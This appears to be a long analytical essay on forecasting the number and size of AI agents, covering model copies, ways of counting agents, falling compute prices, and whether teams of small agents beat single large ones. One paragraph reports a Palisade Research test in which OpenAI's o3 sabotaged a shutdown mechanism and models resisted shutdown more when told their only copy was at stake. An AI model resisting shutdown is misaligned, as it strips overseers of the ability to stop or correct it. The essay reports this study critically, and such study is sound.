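Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise to expose the merged project's wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models and would work more closely with the government. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance, but it calls the question very uncertain. It also rejects the claim that national security makes a merger inevitable, since governments can work with several developers through defence contracts and partnerships.

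A single project could take different forms. Forethought suggests one that only trains and safety-tests models, then shares models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which adapt them and compete to sell access. The insurer could still choose between vendors and switch when its contract ended, but they would all be selling versions of the same model.

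## The case for a few models run as many copies

A forecast of many agents and a forecast of few models can both be right, because one developer's model can run as millions of instances, each working for somebody different. A planner therefore needs to know both the number of agents and the number of models.

People who expect a few models to run as many independent copies usually agree with those who forecast a few large systems that training costs will keep the number of developers small. They disagree about what the copies will do. In the automated Google that Patel imagines, every copy serves one chief executive, and a central system absorbs what the copies learn. Independent copies would work for rival owners and keep their clients' secrets, and they might never exchange a message. They would still share whatever the developer trained into the model, including its mistakes.

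### Many descendants, few ancestors

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects "a vast ecology" of personal agents, services and robots. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay for the Cosmos Institute in a personal capacity. Like Tomašev and colleagues, he expects cost to favour specialised agents. He argues that developers will make these agents by compressing very general models, training smaller models to imitate them and tuning the results for particular jobs. Many of the agents may "descend from a few common foundational ancestors".

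Krier is mainly interested in what such agents could do for their owners. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap, and Krier thinks agents would make it cheap. The agent of a parent whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using the street, and a truck's agent would pay or reroute the truck. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price. The factory would negotiate with a single party, although 10,000 agents would still be running.

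This requires agents loyal to different people, but it doesn't require different models. The truck's agent and the parent's agent could be copies of the same model with different instructions. It is unclear whether two copies would bargain as hard against each other as two different models would. If the model had a weakness as a negotiator, both sides would have it.

Krier thinks the number of companies that make general models is growing, and that many more can adapt somebody else's. His essay therefore supports the claim that agents share a common ancestry, but not the claim that the number of developers will stay small, which has to rest on the cost of training.

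Adaptation also makes it harder to decide what counts as one model. If 500 firms each retrain a vendor's model on their own records, there are 500 models derived from one original. When the question is about shared flaws, it is probably better to count them as one model, at least if the retraining is light.

Hadfield and Koh describe market forces that could raise or lower the number of models. Agents might work better with others of the same type, as telephones are more useful when everybody is on the same network. That would favour a few popular models. But a different type might compete better, perhaps by exploiting the popular type's habits, and that would favour variety. Agents also produce training data as they work, and a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents at once, which favours whichever firm already runs the most. Hadfield and Koh present these forces as possibilities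 for other economists to study, and nobody has yet shown which is strongest.

### Copies trained as a team

Copies of a model can also work on the same job for the same owner. In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that developers would train models to start and coordinate copies of themselves. At the time, people mostly arranged this by hand. In Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for answering research questions, a lead agent passed subtasks to helpers, but Anthropic fixed the helpers' roles and number in written instructions.

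On Anthropic's internal test, this team of copies outperformed a single instance of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such teams to the extra tokens. A single instance couldn't have made good use of that many tokens, because models at the time lost track of very long texts. Splitting the work gave each copy a shorter text.

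Epoch AI expects training to replace the handwritten instructions because it has replaced similar ones before. People used to add "let's think step by step" to their requests, until developers trained models to reason without it. Coordination also matters more when copies can interfere with each other's work, as when two of them edit the same software.

However, teams help most with tasks that split into parts needing little shared information. Epoch AI believes most economically relevant tasks are like this but calls the true fraction an open problem. Its forecast covers only one to two years. After that, Epoch AI can't rule out a new kind of model that does the parallel work internally. One instance could then replace a hundred copies and produce the same output.

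Part of the forecast seems to have come true. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes the developer of the model Kimi K2.5, who claims that it can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents by itself.

Teams are hard to place on the grid because a planner can count a team as one large agent or as several smaller ones. Suppose a lead agent and four helpers together use 3.75 times as much computing as the single agent they replace. The planner could record this as one agent 3.75 times the old size, or as five agents each three-quarters of the old size. Both descriptions fit the equation N = B / (p × k) with the same budget and price, so the planner's choice determines how much of the growth counts as number and how much as size.

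### Where does one agent end?

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, begin with a story set in 2030. Somebody lets an AI system, Claude, improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents, while Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the change. It is also unclear whether the original Claude and its copies were one agent or 18.

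We can usually tell people apart by their bodies, but we can't tell AI agents apart by their hardware, because even one conversation may move between chips in several data centres. Arbel and colleagues propose using goals instead, so that an agent is whatever acts as if it were pursuing one coherent set of goals. This test doesn't require consciousness, but it is hard to apply because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. An agent can also change gradually, with a new model one month and new instructions the next, until nothing of the original is left.

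If all copies of a model share the same goals, closing one conversation does little to hinder those goals, because the other copies carry on. If each conversation has its own goals, closing it ends an agent that may have reason to resist. Palisade Research tested several models in situations where they faced being shut down, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models care about their copies. The effect of one sentence in a prompt is weak evidence for that, especially since o3 resisted less when the researchers wrote "the machine" instead of "yourself".

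Anyone who forecasts a society, with or without AI, has to decide who the players are, and forecasters often don't state their choice. The players could be people, companies, AI models, or teams that mix people and machines. A forecaster who treats models as the players will worry about a model with bad goals, while one who treats companies as the players may worry about an AI-run company that does harm even though each of its agents behaves well.

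*The Macroagent Ontology*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the word *macroagent* for the larger kind of player, defined as a process that optimises for something and contains smaller agents. Teams, companies and markets are examples. A macroagent also has a memory, which is the information its members share, and mechanisms, which are the rules for how they interact. A carmaker's memory includes product designs and customer records, and its mechanisms include hiring and budgets. A macroagent's aims can differ from those of its members. According to the essay, companies often pursue profit with fewer scruples than most of their employees would. The essay reserves the word "agent" for humans and individual AI systems, though a very coherent macroagent might also count as one.

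A modeller who simulates a market of AI agents still has to choose and write the agents first. If the modeller rewards them for cooperating and they cooperate, the result only repeats the assumption. Ordinary statistics have a related weakness. An economist can forecast next year's employment without modelling every worker because next year's workers will be much like this year's. That may not be true of agents that copy themselves, merge and disappear.

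This objection applies to the grid, since one of its axes assumes that there will be something stable to count. Some counts may still be useful, but planners have to give a reason for the one they choose.

### Four parts that need not be together

An agent needs four things: goals, situational awareness (knowledge of the circumstances that bear on those goals), planning capacity to choose what to do, and implementation capacity to do it. The boundary is hard to draw because these four can be separated. We rarely notice this because a person has all four in one body.

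Even among people, the goal, knowledge, plan and action behind a project can come from different individuals. Someone who wants a house may supply only the goal, while a surveyor knows the ground, an architect draws up the plan and a builder carries it out. Each of these people is still a complete agent with their own life and aims, whereas a part of an AI system may not be.

Consider the insurer's claims system:

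| What an agent needs | Where the insurer gets it |
|---|---|
| Goals | A written claims policy |
| Situational awareness | A database of customers and past claims |
| Planning capacity | The vendor's model |
| Implementation capacity | Software that sends letters and payments |

None of these parts is an agent by itself, so the number of agents we count depends on which part we use to tell them apart. If the insurer replaces the vendor's model but keeps everything else, it may be reasonable to call the result the same agent with a better planner. If it keeps the model but rewrites the policy, the same planner now serves a different goal.

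This matters when many organisations rent the same part. Five hundred firms could each have their own goals and databases but get their plans from the same planner. That might be harmless if the planner had no aims of its own, but developers may find it difficult to train a powerful planner without accidentally giving it some. Those aims could then influence the plans of all 500 firms.

### The edge of the firm

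Hadfield and Koh don't define where one AI agent ends, but they come closer to the problem when they discuss firms. Like Dai, they think AI could remove the coordination problems that keep firms from growing. They cite a model in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. In an earlier version of their chapter, they also say that large firms don't necessarily have market power.

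The firm's legal boundary also becomes less useful to regulators. An inspector can crash-test a car without seeing how the factory made it, but Hadfield and Koh say that evaluating a frontier model requires access to its training data and methods, which companies keep secret. They ask whether the law should allow more information to leave the firm.

Law has created units before. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its population as early as the fourth century BC to make taxation easier. They say a government could either link each AI agent to an accountable person or organisation through registration, much as an agent identifier would, or make the agent a legal person with assets that a court could seize.

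Arbel and colleagues combine the two in an *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. Every official act would need a digital certificate that can be traced to the owners. An AI manager that shared control with systems pursuing other goals would risk losing the company's money, so managers should admit only systems whose goals match their own. Companies that chose badly would go bankrupt. Over time, each company would come to consist of systems that share goals, and nobody would have to work out in advance where one agent ended.

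This cleverly avoids the philosophical questions, but it works only if the managers want resources, respond sensibly to penalties and can recognise which other AI systems share their goals. Human developers can't yet do this last task reliably.

### Counting 10,000 copies at 500 firms

Suppose 500 firms rent the same model without adapting it. Each runs 20 instances, so 10,000 are running at once. Every instance uses 5 chip-hours a day at 20 cents an hour, which makes the total bill $10,000 a day.

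There is one model, and there are 10,000 instances and 500 principals. The number of independent decision-makers takes more work. One way to estimate it is to ask how many unrelated agents would have errors that average out equally well:

independent decision-makers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of instances and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. If r is 0, all 10,000 instances are independent, and if r is 1, they amount to a single decision-maker. If r is 0.1, they amount to about 10 independent decision-makers.

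The 0.1 is only an illustration, since Hadfield and Koh give no measurement of how correlated copies' mistakes are. The correlation would also vary with the task. One copy might misread handwriting that the others read correctly, while a trick that fools one copy might fool them all.

Doubling the number of copies to 20,000 leaves the formula's result at about 10, while splitting the original 10,000 evenly between two models whose errors are unrelated raises it to about 20. Real models learn from much of the same text, so a second vendor's model would probably help less than that, but it should still help more than extra copies of the first vendor's model.

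To place this world on the grid, let "many" mean more than 100:

| What the planner counts | Number | Chip-hours per day for each | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 10,000 | 5 | Cheap and many |
| Principals | 500 | 100 | Cheap and many |
| Independent decision-makers | About 10 | About 5,000 | Cheap and few |
| Models | 1 | 50,000 | Cheap and few |

The same firms, chips and bill fall into two different cells, depending on which count is used. If the cut-off for "many" were raised to more than 1,000, the count of principals would move to "cheap and few". At $2 per chip-hour, all four counts would move to the costly row but still be split between "few" and "many".

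The label "cheap and few" doesn't fit this world very well either. The giant agent in that cell spends days on one problem, while this model does 10,000 small jobs. On most days, an insurer dealing with the 500 firms would see an ordinary stream of claims and letters. But if the vendor updated the model, all 500 firms would start arguing their claims differently the next morning. On that day, the count of one would describe the insurer's situation much better than the count of 10,000.

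Pricing is another reason to look beyond the number of principals. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing algorithms, in experiments and in real markets, have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners. They suggest that a vendor could profit by selling agents that are good at this. If the 500 firms were competitors, a competition authority that counted 500 sellers might not notice that they were setting prices almost as a single seller would.

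### A count for each decision

A planner can reply to all this that nobody needs a theory of agency to order chips. Census officials count households without settling what a person is, and they argue about the definition of a household only when it changes the answer. A count has to be good enough for the decision at hand, and different decisions can use different counts:

| Decision | What to count | Why |
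|---|---|---|
| How much capacity a website needs | Instances | Each one can send requests |
| Whom to bill or sue | Principals | Somebody has to pay |
| Which permissions to grant or withdraw | Deployed agents | Permissions belong to a role and outlast any one copy |
| What to test before release or repair afterwards | Models, with their adapted versions | One fault can reach every copy |
| How likely it is that everything fails together | Independent decision-makers | Copies can make the same mistake at once |
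| Whom to penalise when no human is at fault | Groups with shared goals | A penalty deters only the agent whose goals it frustrates |

Arbel and colleagues partly support this reply. They distinguish *thin* identity, which ties an AI system's action to a human principal, from *thick* identity, which separates agents by their goals. Thin identity resembles banks' checks on their customers. It is enough for suing a careless owner, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether 18 copies are one agent. Thick identity is needed only for the harder task of giving AI systems incentives of their own. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to do this because even careful owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. Planners who doubt that penalties can deter an AI system can leave out the last row of the table.

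The reply works less well when people have a reason to change the count. If a government charged a fee for every agent, an operator could describe a lead agent and its 100 helpers as one agent. If it gave each agent a vote in an online negotiation, the same operator would describe them as 101 agents. People can also hide behind chains of companies, but Arbel and colleagues point out that starting another instance is millions of times easier than setting up a company or stealing an identity. A rule based on the number of instances is therefore easy to evade, while one based on principals is somewhat harder. A charge on computing avoids the problem, since the 500 firms use 50,000 chip-hours a day however they divide those hours among agents.

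## Does cheaper computation bring more agents or larger ones?

People who expect many small agents think owners will use cheaper computing mostly to add agents, while people who expect a few large systems think owners will use the savings to make systems larger. Prices, bills and chip sales offer limited evidence about which is more likely.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The usual starting point is a model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They took much of it from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues, which made the same argument about training data instead of computing. Their model describes how a developer turns money into performance:

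performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the developer's investment in training, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

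Cheaper computation has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys higher performance, including for the biggest spenders.

Suppose the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls tenfold a year (an invented figure), and one such level costs $1 billion today. A leading lab with $1 billion can reach it now, a company with $10 million in two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 in five. Access widens, but the lab stays ahead, because after two years its $1 billion buys a model that would cost $100 billion today.

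The access effect pushes towards the "cheap and many" cell of the grid, because more people can afford an agent of a given quality. The performance effect pushes towards the giant-agent version of "cheap and few", but only if the leaders get their extra performance by running larger agents. Better algorithms can also improve an agent without making it larger. Pilz and colleagues note that big spenders can use their computing to run more copies, which would give one company many agents.

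The simple model assumes that every developer's budget stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new techniques, and that they use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop these assumptions later in the paper. Leaders' budgets have grown fastest. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The third assumption matters most for agents. The insurer rents its model and will never train one, so it gets access on the day the vendor starts selling it, at the vendor's price.

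Whether an owner prefers more agents or larger ones should depend on how much extra performance is worth. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so an insurer that wants policy numbers copied from forms gains nothing from a larger agent. When computation gets cheaper, the insurer will process more forms or keep the savings. In direct competition, such as chess, a small advantage can decide the result, and Pilz and colleagues expect the same in trading and law. If the insurer's agent argues with a policyholder's agent over a claim, each side has a reason to buy a slightly better agent than the other's, so both spend their savings on larger agents.

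### Why the price trends disagree

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper run from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, and one series shows it getting more expensive. They can all be right. Suppose the best model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens on a claim, which makes $1. A year later:

- the same model still costs $10 per million tokens, so its price hasn't changed
- a new small model does equally good work for $2 per million tokens, so last year's quality costs 20 cents a claim
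- a new best model also costs $10 per million tokens but reasons five times as long, so the best available work costs $5 a claim

Most of the research follows one of these three prices. The main estimates come from Epoch AI, from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, and from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*:

| Estimate | What stays the same | Period | Change per year |
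|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | Score on a benchmark (a standard test) | Three years up to 2025 | Falls 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, cost of performance | Score on a benchmark | Since 2023 | Falls 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a benchmark run | Score on a benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Capability, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls about 40% |
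| Zhu, matched models | The model itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 7% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best model | Nothing, since the best model keeps changing | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rises 3-fold to 18-fold |

The steepest declines are in the price per token. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines came in the last year of its data, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would last. The price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses.

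Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it used on the test, and looked at the models that offered the best score for the money. The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold on software repairs, but that estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no progress. On the science questions, the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

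They also tried to separate the causes. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year. To remove the effect of competition on vendors' margins, they looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because anyone can host them. The remaining gain, roughly threefold a year, came from better algorithms. So in the equation N = B / (p × k), most of the saving in matching last year's quality comes from a smaller k, and a modest part from a lower p.

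Epoch AI also counted tokens in its 13-fold figure from September 2026. It used the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including the choice of how long a model reasons. The figure starts in 2023 and so includes an early period that Gundlach and colleagues leave out, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhu measures how prices have changed across the whole market, much as a statistics office does for bread or computers. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Vendors rarely cut the price of a model they already sell, so the price of a given model fell only 7% a year. After adjusting for capability, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so all of the capability-adjusted fall comes from new models that do more for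 a similar price.

Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026. The central estimate also ranges from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how measurement error is treated and whether the analysis includes six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. List prices don't show discounts, which could be large for big customers.

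The cost of a completed task would be more useful to a planner than any of these, but its data are the weakest. Zhu published a result for it in August 2026 and withdrew it in a revision that November. He had applied token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to every earlier month, so they couldn't show whether models had begun to use more tokens. His data can't show whether the cost rose or fell, and they don't refute Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models it is based on.

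### The cost of the best agent

Owners who always want the best model have seen their costs rise, because each improvement has needed more extra inference than falling prices could offset. On Gundlach and colleagues' science questions, progress was roughly half as fast when the cost of a run was held fixed. Fixing the cost made much less difference on mathematics and software, perhaps because developers improved those skills through extra training, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. The range of 3-fold to 18-fold is rough, because the estimates for the best models come from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

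By Toby Ord's figures, GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour on tasks that take two hours. A two-hour task therefore costs $240 and a 45-minute task just under $10, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. OpenAI's older o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, more than a person would charge, and it failed half of them.

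Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees that agents are becoming too expensive to compete with human workers. It puts the cost of current frontier models at roughly 3% of the human cost on tasks they succeed at half the time, and says this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. On this view, bills are going up because agents are doing longer jobs. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because they cover different models and because the cost depends heavily on how much performance the owner tries to get from a model. In Ord's data, Grok 4 ranges from $0.40 an hour at its most economical to $13 an hour at the point where extra spending stops helping.

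The argument matters for the grid because a longer job doesn't need a larger agent. An agent that works for two days instead of two hours is the same size, measured in computing per day, but its owner needs more instances to get through the same number of jobs. Redwood Research's explanation therefore fits a world with more agents running at once. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit larger agents better, since the test questions stayed the same and the computing spent on each one grew, though some of that growth may come from a model of the same size running for longer.

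The best agents may not keep getting more expensive. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that letting a model reason longer is often more efficient than training it more, for tasks it can already do with enough effort. But it said the evidence on the cost of such training was limited, and thought developers had probably become much more efficient at it since o3.

### How many could run

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents the same chips can run by a factor of about ten or more. At the upper end, there would be about as many frontier agents as American workers, and Epoch AI asked in its newsletter whether there would be enough work for them.

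Capacity is also growing faster than one would estimate from chip sales. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that includes memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. An agent must keep its working data in memory, so a planner who measures the cost of computation by arithmetic alone will underestimate how many agents the new chips can run.

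All such estimates depend on what counts as an agent or a worker. When Denain and colleagues converted OpenAI's computing power into human-brain equivalents, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they got about 100,000 workers, roughly 500 times fewer than their own method gave.

These figures also all describe what the chips could do. No public series appears to track how many agents are running across the market. Surveys can show how widely people use them. In one by Epoch AI and Ipsos in August 2026, one in five of 1,106 employed Americans said that AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. But a worker who delegates one memo a month would give the same answer as one who keeps 50 instances busy all day.

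### What companies do about the bill

McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that company spending on language models tripled during 2025. In one McKinsey survey, 93% of respondents had gone over their AI budgets. In another, a fifth said their organisations had restricted AI use because of its running costs. McKinsey sells advice on controlling such costs, so these numbers are best taken as a rough guide.

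Its explanation is that agents work in expensive ways. A model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent often resends everything it has read so far at each step. An agent doing a programming task can use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about the same kind of problem. About 60% of the cost goes on checking and repairing the first answer. The same programming task can cost 30 times as much on one attempt as on another, which makes budgeting difficult even when prices are stable.

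A company with a rising bill can pay more, run fewer agents, or send easy work to smaller models. McKinsey recommends the smaller models and says companies often use expensive ones for simple tasks. Some of the growth in agent size may therefore be unintended, and software that better matches tasks to models could reverse it without any change in prices.

Companies still have good reasons to pay for larger agents when the work is harder. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own real work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. A buyer with that kind of work could still benefit from a better agent.

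### More developers and the same leaders

The access effect should also increase the number of developers. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models trained with more than a fixed, large amount of computation will grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 at the start of 2030. But any fixed amount becomes smaller relative to what the leaders use as they spend more. Epoch AI (2026) reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, a developer that matched the leaders today and then kept its budget constant would, after three years, be spending about a fortieth as much as they do.

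Open-weight models show both effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that put these models between a few months and a year behind the best closed ones. In their data, which run to November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models got the highest scores. Buyers who need the best performance now have to choose among a few developers. If the lag is still about a year, they could instead wait that long and get the same performance from an open model, at perhaps a fifth to a tenth of today's cost.

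It is harder to say how long any one developer stays in front, since that depends on the test. In November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so no company had the frontier to itself. To stay there, Anthropic is increasing its spending on computing 4-fold a year and OpenAI 3-fold, according to Epoch AI. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%.

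Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though they lead in capability, together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so most of the capacity that could run agents was in use elsewhere. Heim and Pilz write in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will develop, and these figures don't settle the question.

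### Dividing the gain

The price trends can at least show how much room owners have. Take a company that used the best model for everything at the start of 2025 and whose AI bill then tripled, in line with McKinsey's figure. With Gundlach and colleagues' rates of change, a year later it could afford:

| How the company spends the money | Jobs at last year's quality | Jobs at the new best quality |
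|---|---|---|
| All on last year's quality | 15 to 30 times the old number | None |
| All on the best model | None | Between a sixth of the old number and the same number |
| Half on each | 7.5 to 15 times the old number | Between a twelfth and a half of the old number |

In the last row, the cheaper agents get at least 94% of the jobs but only half the money. A planner would therefore conclude that the gain went into more agents if they counted jobs, but that it was split evenly between more agents and larger ones if they looked at spending.

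Agent size is also moving in two directions, which an average would hide. At the frontier, the cost of a test run rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year while hardware became about 30% cheaper. If vendors' margins stayed the same, the computing used per run grew about 4-fold to 26-fold. All the savings on hardware went into larger or longer-running agents, and buyers paid extra. By the same arithmetic, the computing needed to match the previous year's quality fell 3.5-fold to 7-fold each year.

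Nobody outside the vendors seems to know how buyers divide their money between the two kinds of agent. Zhu has one hint, from 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025. Their quality-adjusted price fell about 86% in a year with all models weighted equally, and about 95% with more weight on the most-used models. Buyers there seem to have favoured the models whose capability was getting cheaper fastest, which fits the access effect. But the data cover only one marketplace in one year, and it's impossible to tell from the tokens how many agents produced them.

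Better data would not be hard to collect. Zhu asks for monthly measurements of how many tokens each model needs per task. If vendors also published how their sales divide between models and how many instances they run at once, a planner could directly calculate how computation is split between more agents and larger ones.

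## Can several small agents match one large one?

An owner who can afford more computing can use it to run one large agent or a team of small ones that share the job. Comparisons between the two are often biased toward the team because it usually gets more computing. For example, Anthropic's team of Claude copies used several times as many tokens as the single instance it outperformed. A fair test has to hold computing constant, or at least measure it, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 do.

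Most of the experiments are about whether an owner who has already chosen a model should give all the computing to one agent or split it among several. That is a different question from whether a team built on a small model can match a single agent built on a large one.

### Four ways to organise a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system by four parts: a set of agents, the environment they share, a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and an orchestration policy (how the system combines their work and when it stops). Each agent has a model that reasons, a set of actions it can take with tools, a memory, and a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen so far. A system is multi-agent if it has two or more agents, so one agent that checks its own work is still a single-agent system.

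They compare a single agent with four kinds of team:

| Pattern | Who exchanges messages | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody. A program joins the answers together | Three agents each assess the whole claim |
| Centralised | Each agent and a coordinator | A coordinator sends one agent to check the policy and another to check the garage's invoice |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other | Three agents debate the claim until they agree |
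| Hybrid | Each agent and a coordinator, plus some agents directly | The coordinator assigns the work, but the policy agent can also question the invoice agent |

### Eight billion parameters against 32 billion

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of small agents against large ones. The experiments used Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, in sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The team of agents was centralised, with a coordinator that planned the work and passed subtasks to three specialists, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The single agents had the same tools and used them directly.

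These are the percentages of correct answers. Both single agents reasoned at length before acting, and in the team only the coordinator did.

| | Assistant tasks (GAIA) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Linking several facts (MuSiQue) | Expert questions (HLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, 8 billion | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Team, 8 billion | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
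| Single agent, 32 billion | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

The team roughly matched an agent with four times as many parameters. Its one clear win, a ten-point lead on the AIME mathematics test, may reflect a difference of only six answers, because all the AIME scores are consistent with a total of 60 answers.

Żywot and colleagues measured how much computing the team and the single agents used but didn't equalise it, and the team used less. It needed 9,100 to 11,700 tokens per query, while the single 8-billion-parameter agent needed 19,500 when it reasoned. Without reasoning, the team took 7.9 seconds per query, compared with 32.9 for the 32-billion-parameter agent, but got only 20% of the mathematics right. When the coordinator reasoned, the team took about 8.5 seconds, which is the fairer figure to put beside the scores.

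Much of the saving in tokens came from the team's coordinator working from a short summary of what the team had found. A single agent had no such summary and reread its whole history at every step. With good notes, it might have saved many of the same tokens, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of better notes. A model with 32 billion parameters is also far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, so the result doesn't show that small agents can replace them.

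On the assistant tasks, a team with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as coordinator scored 23.0% with 1.7-billion-parameter specialists and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter ones. That fits a world in which one capable planner directs many small helpers. But when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams for web research, strong specialists under a weak coordinator did better than weak specialists under a strong one in all three model families they tried. Whether the coordinator or the specialists should get the larger model therefore seems to depend on the job.

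### Jobs that split and jobs that don't

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, each as a single agent and in all four kinds of team. One model was withdrawn before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, agent setup and benchmark. Each combination was tested on 50 to 100 tasks for four of the benchmarks, and on 20 tasks for the software repair and command-line benchmarks. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

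| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to the single agent | Worst team, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

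Financial analysis splits easily. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent had to work through the same sources one after another and didn't get far enough into any of them. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Across all tasks and teams, using a team had an average effect of −0.3%.

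Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. In the study's statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when s is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, extra agents should help, and above it they should hurt.

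Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple reason to expect some threshold of this kind. Suppose a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If a share p of the answers is right to begin with, the round changes that share by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is positive only when p is below a / (a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones, the threshold is 60%. Agents that start at 50% gain five points from a round, and agents that start at 80% lose ten. Good agents have many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix.

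The 45% threshold is less reliable than the general pattern. The 0.040 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 estimate was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six benchmarks. They offer the threshold as a practical rule for the kinds of task they tested.

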